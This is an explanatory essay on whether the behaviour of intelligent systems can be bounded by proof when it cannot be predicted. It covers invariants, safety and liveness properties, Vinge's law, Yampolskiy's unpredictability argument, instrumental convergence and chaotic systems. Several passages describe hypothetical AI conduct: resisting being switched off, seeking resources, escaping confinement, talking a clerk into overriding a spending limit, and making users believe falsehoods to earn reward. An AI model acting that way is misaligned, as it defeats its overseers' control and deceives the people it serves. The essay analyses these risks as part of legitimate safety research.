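# Predicting intelligent systems and proving limits on what they do

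## Detailed prediction, constraints and guarantees

Game theory, cryptography, control engineering and software verification all deal with something nobody can predict exactly, whether an opponent, an attacker, a disturbance or a user. Researchers in these fields can still prove that a system will never do certain things. Artificial intelligence raises the same two questions more sharply: what will the system do, and will everything it might do stay within some limit?

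A *trace*, or behaviour, is the sequence of states that a system goes through in one run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every trace as infinite, repeating the last state forever when a program stops. A *detailed prediction* specifies in advance which trace will occur, or at least the next action. A *constraint*, or coarse property, is a condition that many different traces satisfy, such as "the value is never odd". Mathematically, it is the set of those traces. A *guarantee* is a proof, under stated assumptions, that every possible trace of the system belongs to that set, or that violations have at most a stated probability.

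People disagree about whether it is possible to guarantee limits on a system whose behavior can't be predicted in detail. Some argue that nobody can promise what a system won't do without foreseeing what it will do, and that this problem gets worse as systems become more intelligent. Others argue that proofs can keep even a very capable AI within limits its designers choose. An early statement of this second view comes from a strategy discussion that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group working on the safety of future AI, held with three guests on 27 October 2013 and published as a summary and edited transcript (MIRI, 2014). Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, drew a comparison with autopilot software, whose engineers want "certain kinds of guarantees about the constraints of the behavior of the system". Guarantees of this kind require less than predicting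 exactly what the system will do. Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, summed up the participants' disagreement as a choice between trying harder for formal proofs and turning to statistics.

### A counter and an unknown chooser

A counter starts at 10, and at every step a chooser either adds 2 or subtracts 4. Nobody knows how the chooser decides. It may toss a coin, follow a plan, or be a far better mathematician than anyone watching.

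Twenty steps allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 different sequences of moves. If the chooser adds *a* times, it subtracts 20 − *a* times, and the counter ends at 10 + 2*a* − 4(20 − *a*) = 6*a* − 70. Since *a* runs from 0 to 20, there are 21 possible end values, from −70 to 50 in steps of 6. Of the possible sequences, 184,756 end at −10 and only one ends at 50. To predict the trace, a forecaster has to pick one sequence out of more than a million, or out of more than a trillion for 40 steps.

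Now ask something coarser: can the counter ever show 7? The proof that it cannot takes a few lines.

1. At the start the value is 10, which is even.
2. Suppose the value is even after some number of steps, so that it equals 2*m* for a whole number *m*. The next value is either 2*m* + 2 = 2(*m* + 1) or 2*m* − 4 = 2(*m* − 2). Both are even.
3. By induction the value is even after every step, however long the run. Since 7 is odd, the counter never shows 7.

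This argument doesn't depend on the chooser's intelligence or aims. A highly intelligent chooser that wanted a 7 above all else would fail just as a coin would. Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, likewise treats a program's user as a source of arbitrary choices and requires a correct program to behave properly under all of them.

"The value is even" is an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every permitted step, so it is always true. This method of proof goes back to the computer scientist Robert Floyd. MIT OpenCourseWare's *State Machines* (2015) teaches it as Floyd's Invariant Principle, a form of induction for step-by-step processes.

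Finding the right invariant takes some thought. It would be natural to try the induction directly on "the value is not 7", and it fails. The number 5 satisfies that condition, and adding 2 to it gives 7. The counter never actually reaches 5, but nothing in the condition "not 7" excludes it. One has to prove something stronger than one wanted. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, makes the point in general terms: the condition must survive a step from any state that satisfies it, even a state that no run can reach. (He calls such a condition an inductive invariant, and uses the bare word for anything true in every state of every run.)

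Even software with no intelligence can be hard to predict in detail and still have provable limits. Lamport describes a program in which *N* processes each read a shared number, initially 0, and then write back one more than they read. The final value is *N* if they take turns, but 1 if they all read before any of them writes. The programmer does not control this timing, but can still prove that the final value always lies between 1 and *N*.

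A full prediction of a run would show whether it meets any given constraint, because one could write out the trace and inspect it. But knowing that a constraint holds does not give a full prediction. For example, knowing that the counter stays even rules out none of the 1,048,576 sequences. Prediction is harder in the sense that it requires enough information to answer every question about the run, while a guarantee requires only enough to answer one. Lamport notes that for programs written in practice, an explicit formula for each successive state is almost always too complicated to be useful, so he reasons from the starting condition and the rule for a single step.

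Not every constraint is this easy to prove. "The counter is below 50 after 20 steps" holds exactly when the chooser subtracts at least once, which can't be proved without knowing something about the chooser. Some constraints are also hard because no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program satisfies them. Still, the counter shows that we can sometimes guarantee something about a system that nobody can predict. The serious dispute is whether the constraints people want from advanced AI are like evenness, which has a short proof covering every choice, or depend on predicting what the system will choose.

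### Safety and liveness

Constraints come in two basic types that call for different proofs. Lamport (1977) introduced the distinction in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* while looking for proofs about programs with several processes running at once. Most such programs never stop. A *safety property* requires that something never happens, such as two processes using the same printer at the same moment. A *liveness property* requires that something eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer.

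Alpern and Schneider defined liveness exactly and presented the definition alongside one of safety. A property *P* is a set of traces.

- *P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*. The violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards repairs it.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that lies in *P*. However badly things have gone so far, the good event may still come.

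"The counter is never 7" is a safety property, while "the counter eventually reaches 0" is a liveness property. The liveness property cannot be guaranteed, because the chooser may add 2 forever. Even after a million additions in a row, an observer cannot conclude that it has been violated, because the counter may yet reach 0.

Many requirements combine safety and liveness. For example, a counter may be required to stay positive until it reaches 0, and also to reach 0. The first part, "no negative value before the first 0", is a safety property, and the second, "0 eventually appears", is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the result can be shown without it. Given any property *P*, let *S* contain every trace whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in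 *P*. *S* is a safety property and contains *P*. Let *L* contain the traces in *P* and all traces outside *S*. The traces in both *S* and *L* are then exactly those in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in *L*. If the beginning has a continuation in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*. Otherwise, all its continuations are outside *S* and therefore in *L*.

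The theorem matters because safety and liveness require different proof methods. Safety is proved with an invariant, and liveness with a well-foundedness argument, which identifies a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever. Euclid's algorithm for finding the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers illustrates both. It repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger until they are equal, so 12 and 16 become 12 and 4, then 8 and 4, then 4 and 4. The greatest common divisor of the pair never changes, and this invariant proves that any answer the algorithm gives is correct. The sum of the pair falls at each step, here from 28 to 16 to 12 to 8. Because a positive whole number cannot keep decreasing forever, the algorithm eventually gives an answer, provided that the machine keeps taking steps.

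"Safety" in this technical sense is much weaker than in everyday use. Lamport remarks that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. Liveness is also weak, because "eventually" may mean in a billion years. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "an answer comes within 20 steps" is a safety property because it is violated if no answer has come by step 20. Many of the properties engineers want from a useful machine are safety properties once they include a deadline.

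### Checkers, approximations and certificates

Proofs by hand do not scale to large systems, so engineers write programs that check constraints for them. A checker is *sound* if it never approves a system that violates the constraint, and *complete* if it approves every system that satisfies it. Each property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. But whether a program satisfies a constraint is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly in finite time for every program. A checker that always finishes on arbitrary programs therefore cannot be both sound and complete. Assurance calls for soundness, because an unsound checker lets violations through, which is worse than wasting effort on the false alarms of an incomplete one.

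The usual way to stay sound is *over-approximation*, which means reasoning about a set that contains every behaviour that can occur and some that can't. If everything in that set satisfies the constraint, so does every behaviour that can occur. For example, the counter can hold only 21 values after 20 steps, but the evenness proof covers all even numbers because they are simpler to handle.

A simple invariant can be too coarse to prove a true claim. The counter cannot show 12 after exactly 20 steps, since 12 is not among the 21 possible values, but a checker that uses only evenness cannot approve this claim, because 12 is even. Remainders on division by 6 give a finer invariant that proves it. Adding 2 and subtracting 4 have the same effect on the remainder, because they differ by 6. After 20 steps the remainder is always 2, while the remainder of 12 is 0. The system is the same in both attempts,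 so when a sound checker withholds approval, the system may have a fault or the checker's description of it may be too coarse.

A successful proof provides a *certificate*, which is finite evidence that a simple procedure can check, regardless of who produced it. The certificate that the counter never reaches 7 consists of the property "even" and four facts: 10 is even, adding 2 keeps a number even, subtracting 4 keeps it even, and 7 is odd. Violations of safety also have certificates. The trace 10, 6, 2, 4, 0 disproves the claim that the counter never reaches 0.

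Checking a proof is often far easier than finding one. Lamport describes writing an inductive invariant as a skill that comes only with practice, whereas a machine can verify the finished proof. In MIRI's transcript, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the institute, applied this difference to AI. He said that if all that matters about a component's output is that it is a valid proof, nobody needs to care what produced it. He added the condition that the producer must not be a hostile superintelligence able to break out of its confinement and attack the rest of the system. The condition is needed because checking a proof removes the need to trust the producer's reasoning but does not contain the producer.

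### Expectations, bounds and proofs

Someone who has watched the chooser add 2 at nearly every step may say that the counter will probably finish high. This is an expectation, like saying that a strong chess program will probably win. It can be well founded, but it is not a guarantee, because it comes with no proof of how often it will fail.

A probabilistic bound is a theorem that limits how likely an outcome is, under stated assumptions. If the chooser tosses a fair coin independently at each step, the counter has about a 5.8 per cent chance of finishing above its starting value. That requires at least 14 of the 20 tosses to come up "add", which happens in 60,460 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences. The result depends on the assumption about the coin. A chooser that maximizes the value will add every time and reach 50.

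A proof over all cases, like the one for evenness, needs no assumption about how the chooser picks, so it is the natural goal when the chooser may be clever or hostile. Such a proof is not always possible. No braking system can rule out a collision with a pedestrian who steps out at the last instant, and a bound may be the best anyone can prove in that case. Engineers therefore use both kinds of guarantee. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) fitted simulated cars with deterministic and probabilistic "shields", components meant to prevent collisions with other road users.

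A proof that covers all cases holds only for the model it is based on. The evenness argument depends on the chooser having only two moves. If the chooser could also add 1, or write directly to the memory that holds the counter, the counter could reach 7. Lamport gives a similar warning about Euclid's algorithm, which will not produce the right answer if the operating system can change its two numbers at will. Muehlhauser acknowledged this limit for AI in 2013, saying in MIRI's transcript that engineers already verify core parts of the decision-making algorithms in software agents, but "they can't formally verify against the universe".

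The *specification*, the exact formal statement of the constraint, can be wrong in a different way. A proof establishes the constraint as written, which may not be the one people needed. If the counter stood for a bank balance, the chooser could bring it down to −70 in 20 steps without ever making it odd.

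## Why the moves of a more capable agent cannot be foreseen

The proof that the counter stays even works for any chooser, however clever, but it does not help predict the chooser's next move. If the chooser is better than the forecaster at what it is trying to do, the forecaster cannot predict all its moves, because anyone who could would have to be just as good at it.

### Vinge's law

The idea began as a problem in fiction. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, tried to write something like the story of the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia largely about AI safety, reprints Vinge's account. He concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

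Vinge came to think that forecasters face the same problem as novelists. In *Talk for USENIX'05*, Vinge (2005) traces his public case for this to a January 1983 magazine piece. The best-known version is *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In it, he predicted that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones, and wrote that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate that far already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

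Yudkowsky later condensed the lesson for writers into Vinge's law, his name for the rule that a character can't be significantly smarter than its author. Arbital calls the rule Vinge's Principle when it is applied to real agents, but the reasoning is the same, so this section uses "Vinge's law" for both. The same reasoning applies in chess.

1. Suppose a weaker player can name, for any position, the move that a stronger player would make there.
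2. Anyone who can name a chess move can play it.
3. So the weaker player can ask at every turn what the stronger one would do, and do that. He then plays as the stronger player would in every position and gets the same results.
4. But the stronger player, by assumption, gets better results than the weaker one can. This contradicts step 3, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

Step 1 requires the weaker player to know what the stronger one would do on either side of the board, including the stronger player's mistakes. Step 2 is true of chess but not of everything. A tennis fan may guess where a champion will serve and still be unable to serve that way. The law therefore applies where the skill lies in choosing what to do and carrying out the choice is easy, as in chess, investment or engineering design.

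### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky developed the idea in two blog posts in October 2008. In the later one, *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he asked what it means for a weak player like himself to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is better than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". He couldn't tell their moves apart, and he would predict that either man would play whichever move looked best to Yudkowsky himself. His belief in Kasparov's superiority therefore didn't change his forecast of any single move, but it did change his forecast of the result. He expected the game to end in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would have been evidence against his belief.

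In his other example, a local friend drives a passenger to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger is confident that they will reach the airport even though he can't predict the turns, and he would be just as confident if they had started from another part of town. Being less sure of a capable agent's actions than of their result is called *Vingean uncertainty*.

Uncertainty about a more capable agent's moves differs from ordinary uncertainty about something random. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the difference with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal option. She doesn't need skill to be well calibrated, which means that moves she gives 5 per cent happen about 5 per cent of the time. If there are 20 legal moves,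 giving 5 per cent to each guarantees it. A second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random using the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue in that position. Her forecasts for the two players' next moves are therefore always identical, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

A small game shows how this can happen. Suppose the machine must make ten moves. Each time it has two options, one sound and one losing, and it wins only if all ten moves are sound. The rules determine which option is sound, but working it out takes more calculation than the observer can manage, though Deep Blue can do it. Since she can't tell the options apart, she gives each a 50 per cent probability at every turn, so RandomBlue chooses by tossing a fair coin. She is nearly certain that Deep Blue will win, but RandomBlue has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of making all ten sound moves.

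Strictly speaking, an ideal reasoner could not hold both forecasts. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each taken given the moves before it:

P(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ) = P(*m*₁) × P(*m*₂ | *m*₁) × … × P(*m*ₙ | *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ₋₁)

The probability of a particular game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and the probability of a win is the sum of these products over all the games that end in a win. If two players have the same move-by-move probabilities after every possible history, they have the same probability of winning.

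The observer escapes this only because she is not *logically omniscient*, meaning she doesn't know everything that follows from what she knows. She doesn't know which of the 1,024 sequences wins, so she gives each the same probability. Her confidence in Deep Blue comes from what she knows about how it selects moves. A logically omniscient observer would deduce the sound option at each turn and so forecast Deep Blue's moves exactly. A RandomBlue built from those forecasts would play the same moves as Deep Blue and win every time.

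The observer should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which program made it. Deep Blue plays the move with the highest estimated chance of winning, so if it unexpectedly sacrifices its queen, it must have ranked the sacrifice above all the moves she preferred. The sacrifice is most likely better than she realized, and she should be less hopeful about winning. If RandomBlue makan unexpected queen sacrifice, its random number generator has probably picked a move that she rightly thought was poor, and her chances have probably improved.

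Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* denied that producing predictable results through unpredictable actions is special to intelligence. One commented that people can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter is right about the pattern. The result is predictable because the system picks its actions for their effect on the result, and a very simple device can do that.

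The thermostat also shows that such forecasts depend on assumptions. The room will not stay at 20°C if the heater is too weak or someone leaves the windows open in January. In the airport case, Yudkowsky says the passenger must believe that the driver wants his friend to catch the flight, can plan well enough, and knows the city. These are good reasons for getting into the car, but they don't prove that it will arrive.

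### Yampolskiy's proof and its limits

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents a version of Vinge's law as a theorem about AI. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, even if we know its final goals. His proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

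The proof reaches a contradiction only if "predict the decisions" means predict all of them. A person who predicts most of them may still get the ones that matter wrong. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts 95 per cent of a stronger player's moves, and the errors are independent. The chance of predicting all 40 moves in a game is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. If the forecaster played the predicted moves himself, he would depart from the stronger player's choice twice a game on average, and a single bad move can lose a game of chess. Yampolskiy accepts this reading and writes that the result does not rule out statistical prediction that beats chance.

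Even a weak player can predict a good deal about Kasparov's next move. He will almost certainly not allow checkmate on the following turn if he can avoid it, and if he has only one legal move, he will play it.

Yampolskiy also suggests a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between her and the system she is predicting. RandomBlue is a counterexample. It plays worse than the observer, since she would always play the best move she could see and it does so only sometimes. But if her forecasts are well calibrated, it will surprise her as often as Deep Blue does. Unpredictability alone is therefore no sign of intelligence. Yampolskiy himself quotes an Arbital passage about machines that are less intelligent than humans overall but unpredictable because they search for solutions where humans have trouble looking.

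A later essay, *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, tries to strengthen the proof. It assumes that acting well in a complicated world requires a good internal model of that world, so a more intelligent agent has a better model. To predict such an agent, a forecaster would have to capture that better model using a worse one, which the essay calls a contradiction. But a model that is worse overall can still be better in some areas. A chess coach may lose every game to her pupil and still know that he always opens with the same pawn. The premise makes complete prediction look very hard, but not contradictory.

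### Copies, extra time and simple games

The proof also assumes that the forecaster works unaided. Deep Blue is a program, so anyone with a second machine could run it on the same position and read off the move. Barring differences in timing or random choices, the forecast would be exact. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* allows for this by limiting the claim to prediction "without machine aid". The reasoning behind the law still holds, because a person with a copy of Deep Blue can also *play* as well as Deep Blue. The comparison must therefore include everything available to the forecaster and to the agent.

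Copies are less useful outside games. The copy must receive the same inputs as the original, and an agent that acts in the world receives inputs that nobody has in advance, such as tomorrow's prices or a customer's reply. And if running the system might be dangerous, running a copy to predict its behavior may be dangerous too.

In a comment on the same Arbital page, a reader raises the case of a person who works through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. The person could in principle predict the program's moves correctly, but only long after the game had ended. If a program examines a hundred million positions per second and a person checks one per second, each second of the program's computation would take the person more than three years.

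How much extra time helps a forecaster depends on what makes the other mind better. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. If a weakly superhuman mind thinks a million times faster than a person, one second of its thinking corresponds to about eleven and a half days of ours, so a patient forecaster could hope to work through a single decision as thoroughly. Novelists use extra time in this way, and Arbital reports Larry Niven's observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months.

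To illustrate strong superhumanity, Vinge asked whether a thousand years of running a dog's mind at high speed would add up to any human insight. The comparison somewhat understates human ability. Unlike a dog, a person can follow a written program step by step without understanding what it does, and with enough time could reproduce the moves of any program they could read. But this is far too slow to be useful, and it gives no understanding of the program's strategy.

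Finally, some games are simple enough for a person to play perfectly. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which a person can explore completely. Two competent players always draw, and a superintelligence can do no better. A forecaster may still be unsure of the opponent's next move, because several opening moves are equally good, but the opponent doesn't see anything the forecaster has missed. Arbital adds that this applies only within the game, since a superintelligence might also distract or bribe a human opponent.

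Suppose that an agent reliably achieves more in some domain than a forecaster could with all the skill, time and equipment he has, and that the forecaster can take any action there that he can name. Then he cannot, with those same resources, name every one of the agent's actions in advance. So anyone who builds or approves a more capable successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will do.

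This limit applies to detailed prediction and doesn't settle whether we can predict coarse properties, such as whether the counter stays even. In some games, mathematicians can prove which result a player can force against every possible opponent. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", but his proof supports that conclusion only if making a system safe requires predicting its specific actions.

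### Three grounds for predicting a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was an early critic of the view that we can know nothing about minds greater than our own. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy reprints, he predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several of them competed, economic reasoning would explain some of what they did. And since people will create the first superintelligence, the world would probably end up arranged in whatever way best satisfies the values its creators give it, which leaves a fairly small number of hypotheses about the future.

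Bostrom later gave three general grounds for such predictions, which the anonymous study notes *Direct specification* list as design, inheritance and convergent instrumental reasons. Each supports an expectation, though not a guarantee, about a system that nobody can predict in detail.

We can predict what a system will pursue from what its programmers want, but only if they can give it a goal that it will pursue stably. Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, describe a robot that its makers train to find a red square in a maze. The robot gets good at this, and its makers conclude that it has learned to solve mazes. When they let it out, it gets hold of some red paint and starts painting the ground, because it has learned to seek red under its wheels. Its behaviour in the maze was consistent with either goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum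 point out that the most promising systems today acquire their goals through training like this, and that there is no agreed way to check that a learned goal is the intended one.

Inheritance applies to a system that someone builds from a human template, for example by copying the structure of a particular brain. Such a system might keep the original's motives, so people who knew the original could predict something about the copy. Their predictions are less reliable if the copy is inexact, and become less reliable as the system gains abilities the original never had. Even a perfect copy would be no more predictable than a person we know well, and such people sometimes surprise us, particularly when they gain power.

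The third ground doesn't require knowing the system's goal. In the abstract of *The superintelligent will* (2012), Bostrom argues that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones, because the same means serve many ends. Money and electricity are useful for most projects, and an agent that has been switched off can do little to advance any of them. Arbital gives an example of the same reasoning in reverse, in which someone who found a huge alien machine could recognize its power cables without any idea what the power was for.

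According to the study notes, instrumental convergence becomes a more useful basis for prediction as the agent gets smarter, presumably because a smarter agent is better at spotting useful means. But convergence is a tendency across many goals and situations, and a particular agent may have an unusual goal or be in a situation where the usual means don't help. According to a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), convergence makes a superintelligent AI only "slightly more predictable". The behavior it predicts is also not very reassuring, since an agent that seeks resources and resists being switched off may well come into conflict with people.

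The most confident forecast that Vingean uncertainty allows is that a capable agent will get what it wants, and whether that is good news depends on what it wants. For Deep Blue's opponent, it means losing. For a passenger with a flight to catch, a friend's driving skill is good news only because the friend wants to reach the airport. If the friend wanted the passenger to miss the flight, greater skill would make that more certain. If nobody knew where the friend was heading, the passenger could infer from his skill only that the car would get to wherever he wanted to go. Bostrom argued that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, nobody can infer that an agent's goals are good from how capable it is.

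### Does safety require prediction?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum defend the premise that Yampolskiy's conclusion depends on. They argue that all work on AI safety tries to ensure that a system's outcomes fall within some target set, such as every future in which humanity survives, or every conversation in which the AI doesn't lie to its operators. Ensuring this requires predicting that the outcomes will fall in the set. The more intelligent a system is, the harder it is to predict. If so, safety gets harder as intelligence grows, and may be impossible for a sufficiently intelligent system.

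Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the obvious reply that we can know the next move of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, will bring it closer to winning without predicting the move itself. They agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output. But they deny that knowing a system's goals can replace such predictions, because they see only three things a "goal" could be. It could be a summary of what the system tends to do, but then knowing the goal already requires predicting the behaviour. It could be something the system picked up in training, as the robot did, but then we don't know what it is. Or it could be written directly into the system. That would solve the problem, but they regard it as a technological fantasy for the kinds of system likely to become generally intelligent.

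Another argument is meant to show that a proof of safety is impossible. It starts from the claim that no intelligent system can know for certain how its own deliberation will turn out before it has deliberated. If there were a fairly simple procedure for predicting whether a highly intelligent AI would stay within the target set, the AI could run it on itself and know the outcome of its deliberation in advance. That contradicts the initial claim, so there is no such procedure.

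They admit that the first claim rests on intuition, and that the argument rules out only predictions made with certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high probability, and an AI might do so too. They object to probabilistic methods separately, citing a 1970 theorem that a good controller must contain a model of whatever it controls. A controller for a superintelligent AI would then be as complex as the AI, and potentially as dangerous.

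What this case shows depends on which features of a system someone has to predict. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count any method of telling whether outcomes fall in the target set as a prediction. By their definition, every guarantee is a prediction, so safety necessarily requires one. But Vinge's law is about the difficulty of naming an agent's actions, and that difficulty need not extend to predictions of other kinds. If the target set is "the counter never shows 7", the proof that the counter stays even is a sufficient prediction, and it requires no model of the agent choosing the moves.

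The argument about deliberation fails here too. The chooser can learn for certain from the evenness proof that the counter will never show 7, but it learns nothing about which moves it will decide to make, so its deliberation is as open as before. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that they meant only deliberation that affects the chances of leaving the target set, and that none of the chooser's decisions can affect those chances. This answer seems right, but it greatly narrows their conclusion, because their argument then applies only to constraints that the system could break if it decided to.

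Some useful constraints hold even when nobody can predict what an agent will do. Suppose a trading program can spend money only by sending requests to a bank, and the bank refuses any payment larger than the balance. The program may trade better than any human, and its owners may have no idea what it will buy next, but it cannot overdraw the account. A more intelligent program might still find a way of spending money that its owners never thought of, such as talking a clerk into overriding the limit. Arbital compares people facing a much more advanced agent to someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner, who would not recognize it as a way to cool air. Knowledge of the world can rule out some of these routes. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggests using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities regardless of what an AI wants.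 For example, no amount of intelligence will turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry.

Honesty is different because an AI that can write any sentence can write a false one, and allowing it only true ones would require a check that could recognize all of them. Without such a check, its operators need good reason to think that it aims to tell the truth, though they don't need to foresee each sentence. The opposing argument is strong on this point.

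The task may also get harder as systems improve. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* argues that a small error in a system's goal matters more when the system is better at pursuing it. Suppose developers want true answers but reward an AI for answers that its users believe. Telling the truth may be the easiest way for a weak system to be believed, but a stronger one may be able to make people believe whatever it likes. Its developers would then need to know much more precisely whether it was aiming to tell the truth or to be believed.

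## Systems whose rules are known but whose course is not

Vinge's law applies to a forecaster facing someone better at the task than he is. Exact prediction can also fail for systems with no intelligence, even when the forecaster knows every rule they follow. He may be unable to measure the system's starting state precisely enough, he may be unable to calculate faster than the system runs, or his forecast may change the behavior he is forecasting. In each case he can still know something about what the system will do, and sometimes he can prove it.

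### Sensitivity to the starting point

Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat:

*x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*)

This rule is a case of the logistic map, which the biologist Robert May made famous in 1976, partly as a crude model of how an animal population changes from one generation to the next. The rule is fully known and involves no randomness. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022 and 0.088.

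A change of variable shows why it is still hard to forecast. Write *x* = sin²(π*u*/2), where *u* also runs from 0 to 1. Because 4 sin²*a* cos²*a* = sin²(2*a*), each step of the map doubles the angle. In terms of *u*, the rule is:

- *u* → 2*u* if *u* is at most ½
- *u* → 2 − 2*u* if *u* is more than ½

Each step exactly doubles the distance between two nearby values of *u* on the same side of ½. The gap between two nearby values of *x* grows faster in some places than in others, but on average it also doubles at each step. Two starts that differ by 10⁻¹⁰ therefore differ after 33 steps by roughly 10⁻¹⁰ × 2³³ ≈ 0.86, which is most of the available range. From then on, knowing one orbit (the sequence of values from one start) doesn't help locate the other.

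The number of steps before this happens is the *prediction horizon*. Better measurement extends it only slowly. Each extra decimal digit in the starting value adds about 3.3 steps, since 2^3.3 is about 10. A forecast 1,000 steps ahead therefore needs a starting value correct to about 300 digits, far more than any physical measurement provides.

A faster computer doesn't help. The formula *x*ₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √*x*₀) gives the map's *n*th value without calculating the ones in between, but it multiplies any error in the starting angle by 2ⁿ.

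It is easy to prove that the orbit never leaves the interval from 0 to 1. If *x* is in the interval, then *x*(1 − *x*) is not negative, and it is at most ¼ because it equals ¼ − (*x* − ½)². The next value, 4*x*(1 − *x*), is therefore also between 0 and 1. This is an invariant, like the counter's evenness, and it holds for every starting point in the interval and any number of steps.

We can also say how often a typical orbit visits each part of the interval. Suppose many values of *u* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ones that land in a given short interval after a step come from two intervals half as long, one on each side of ½, so the values are still evenly spread afterwards. A standard theorem about such maps then implies that almost every orbit spends a share of its time in each interval of *u* equal to the interval's length. The condition *x* < 0.1 is the same as

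*u* < (2/π) arcsin √0.1 ≈ 0.205

so a typical orbit spends about 20.5 per cent of its time below 0.1. In terms of *x*, the values follow the *arcsine density*, 1/(π√(*x*(1 − *x*))), which is highest near the two ends. Integrating it from 0 to 0.1 gives the same 20.5 per cent.

Not every orbit is typical. The value 0.75 maps to itself, so an orbit that starts there never goes below 0.1. A start drawn at random has zero probability of being such an exception, but someone who could choose the start could pick one deliberately. Even then, the orbit would stay between 0 and 1.

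*Prediction* (2010) gives a similar example from physics. An office contains roughly 10²⁵ air molecules, each on a chaotic path that nobody could forecast beyond a few collisions. An engineer can still predict the air pressure in the room without tracking any of them.

### Processes without a shortcut

Some systems are hard to predict even from a perfectly known start. An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At every step each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible combinations of three cells, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Reading a rule's eight outputs as a binary number gives its name:

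| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The physicist Stephen Wolfram sorted these automata into four classes by their long-run behaviour. Some settle into a fixed state, some repeat or form nested patterns, some look random, and some produce local structures that move and collide. He conjectured that most automata in the last two classes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that no method can find their state after a million steps much faster than running every step. A counter that adds 2 at each step is reducible, because multiplication gives its millionth value directly.

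Wolfram based the conjecture on numerical experiments, and others have had trouble even stating it precisely. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) sought a robust formal definition, but *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) still described one as lacking. The 2013 paper proposes, roughly, that a process is irreducible if computing its *n*th value requires following approximately the same path as computing all the earlier values in turn. The usual measures of computational difficulty don't settle the matter because they describe how running time grows over a whole family of inputs, while Wolfram's question, as *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) points out, applies to a single run from one fixed start.

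The firmest result concerns rule 110, which is *universal*, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation a computer can. No algorithm can therefore answer every question about its long-run behaviour. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld treat this as proof that rule 110 is irreducible, and they knew of no other elementary rule that had been proved so. But the result falls somewhat short of Wolfram's claim. Anyone can find the state after a million steps by running the automaton, and the lack of an algorithm for questions about the unlimited future doesn't rule out a quicker way to find that state.

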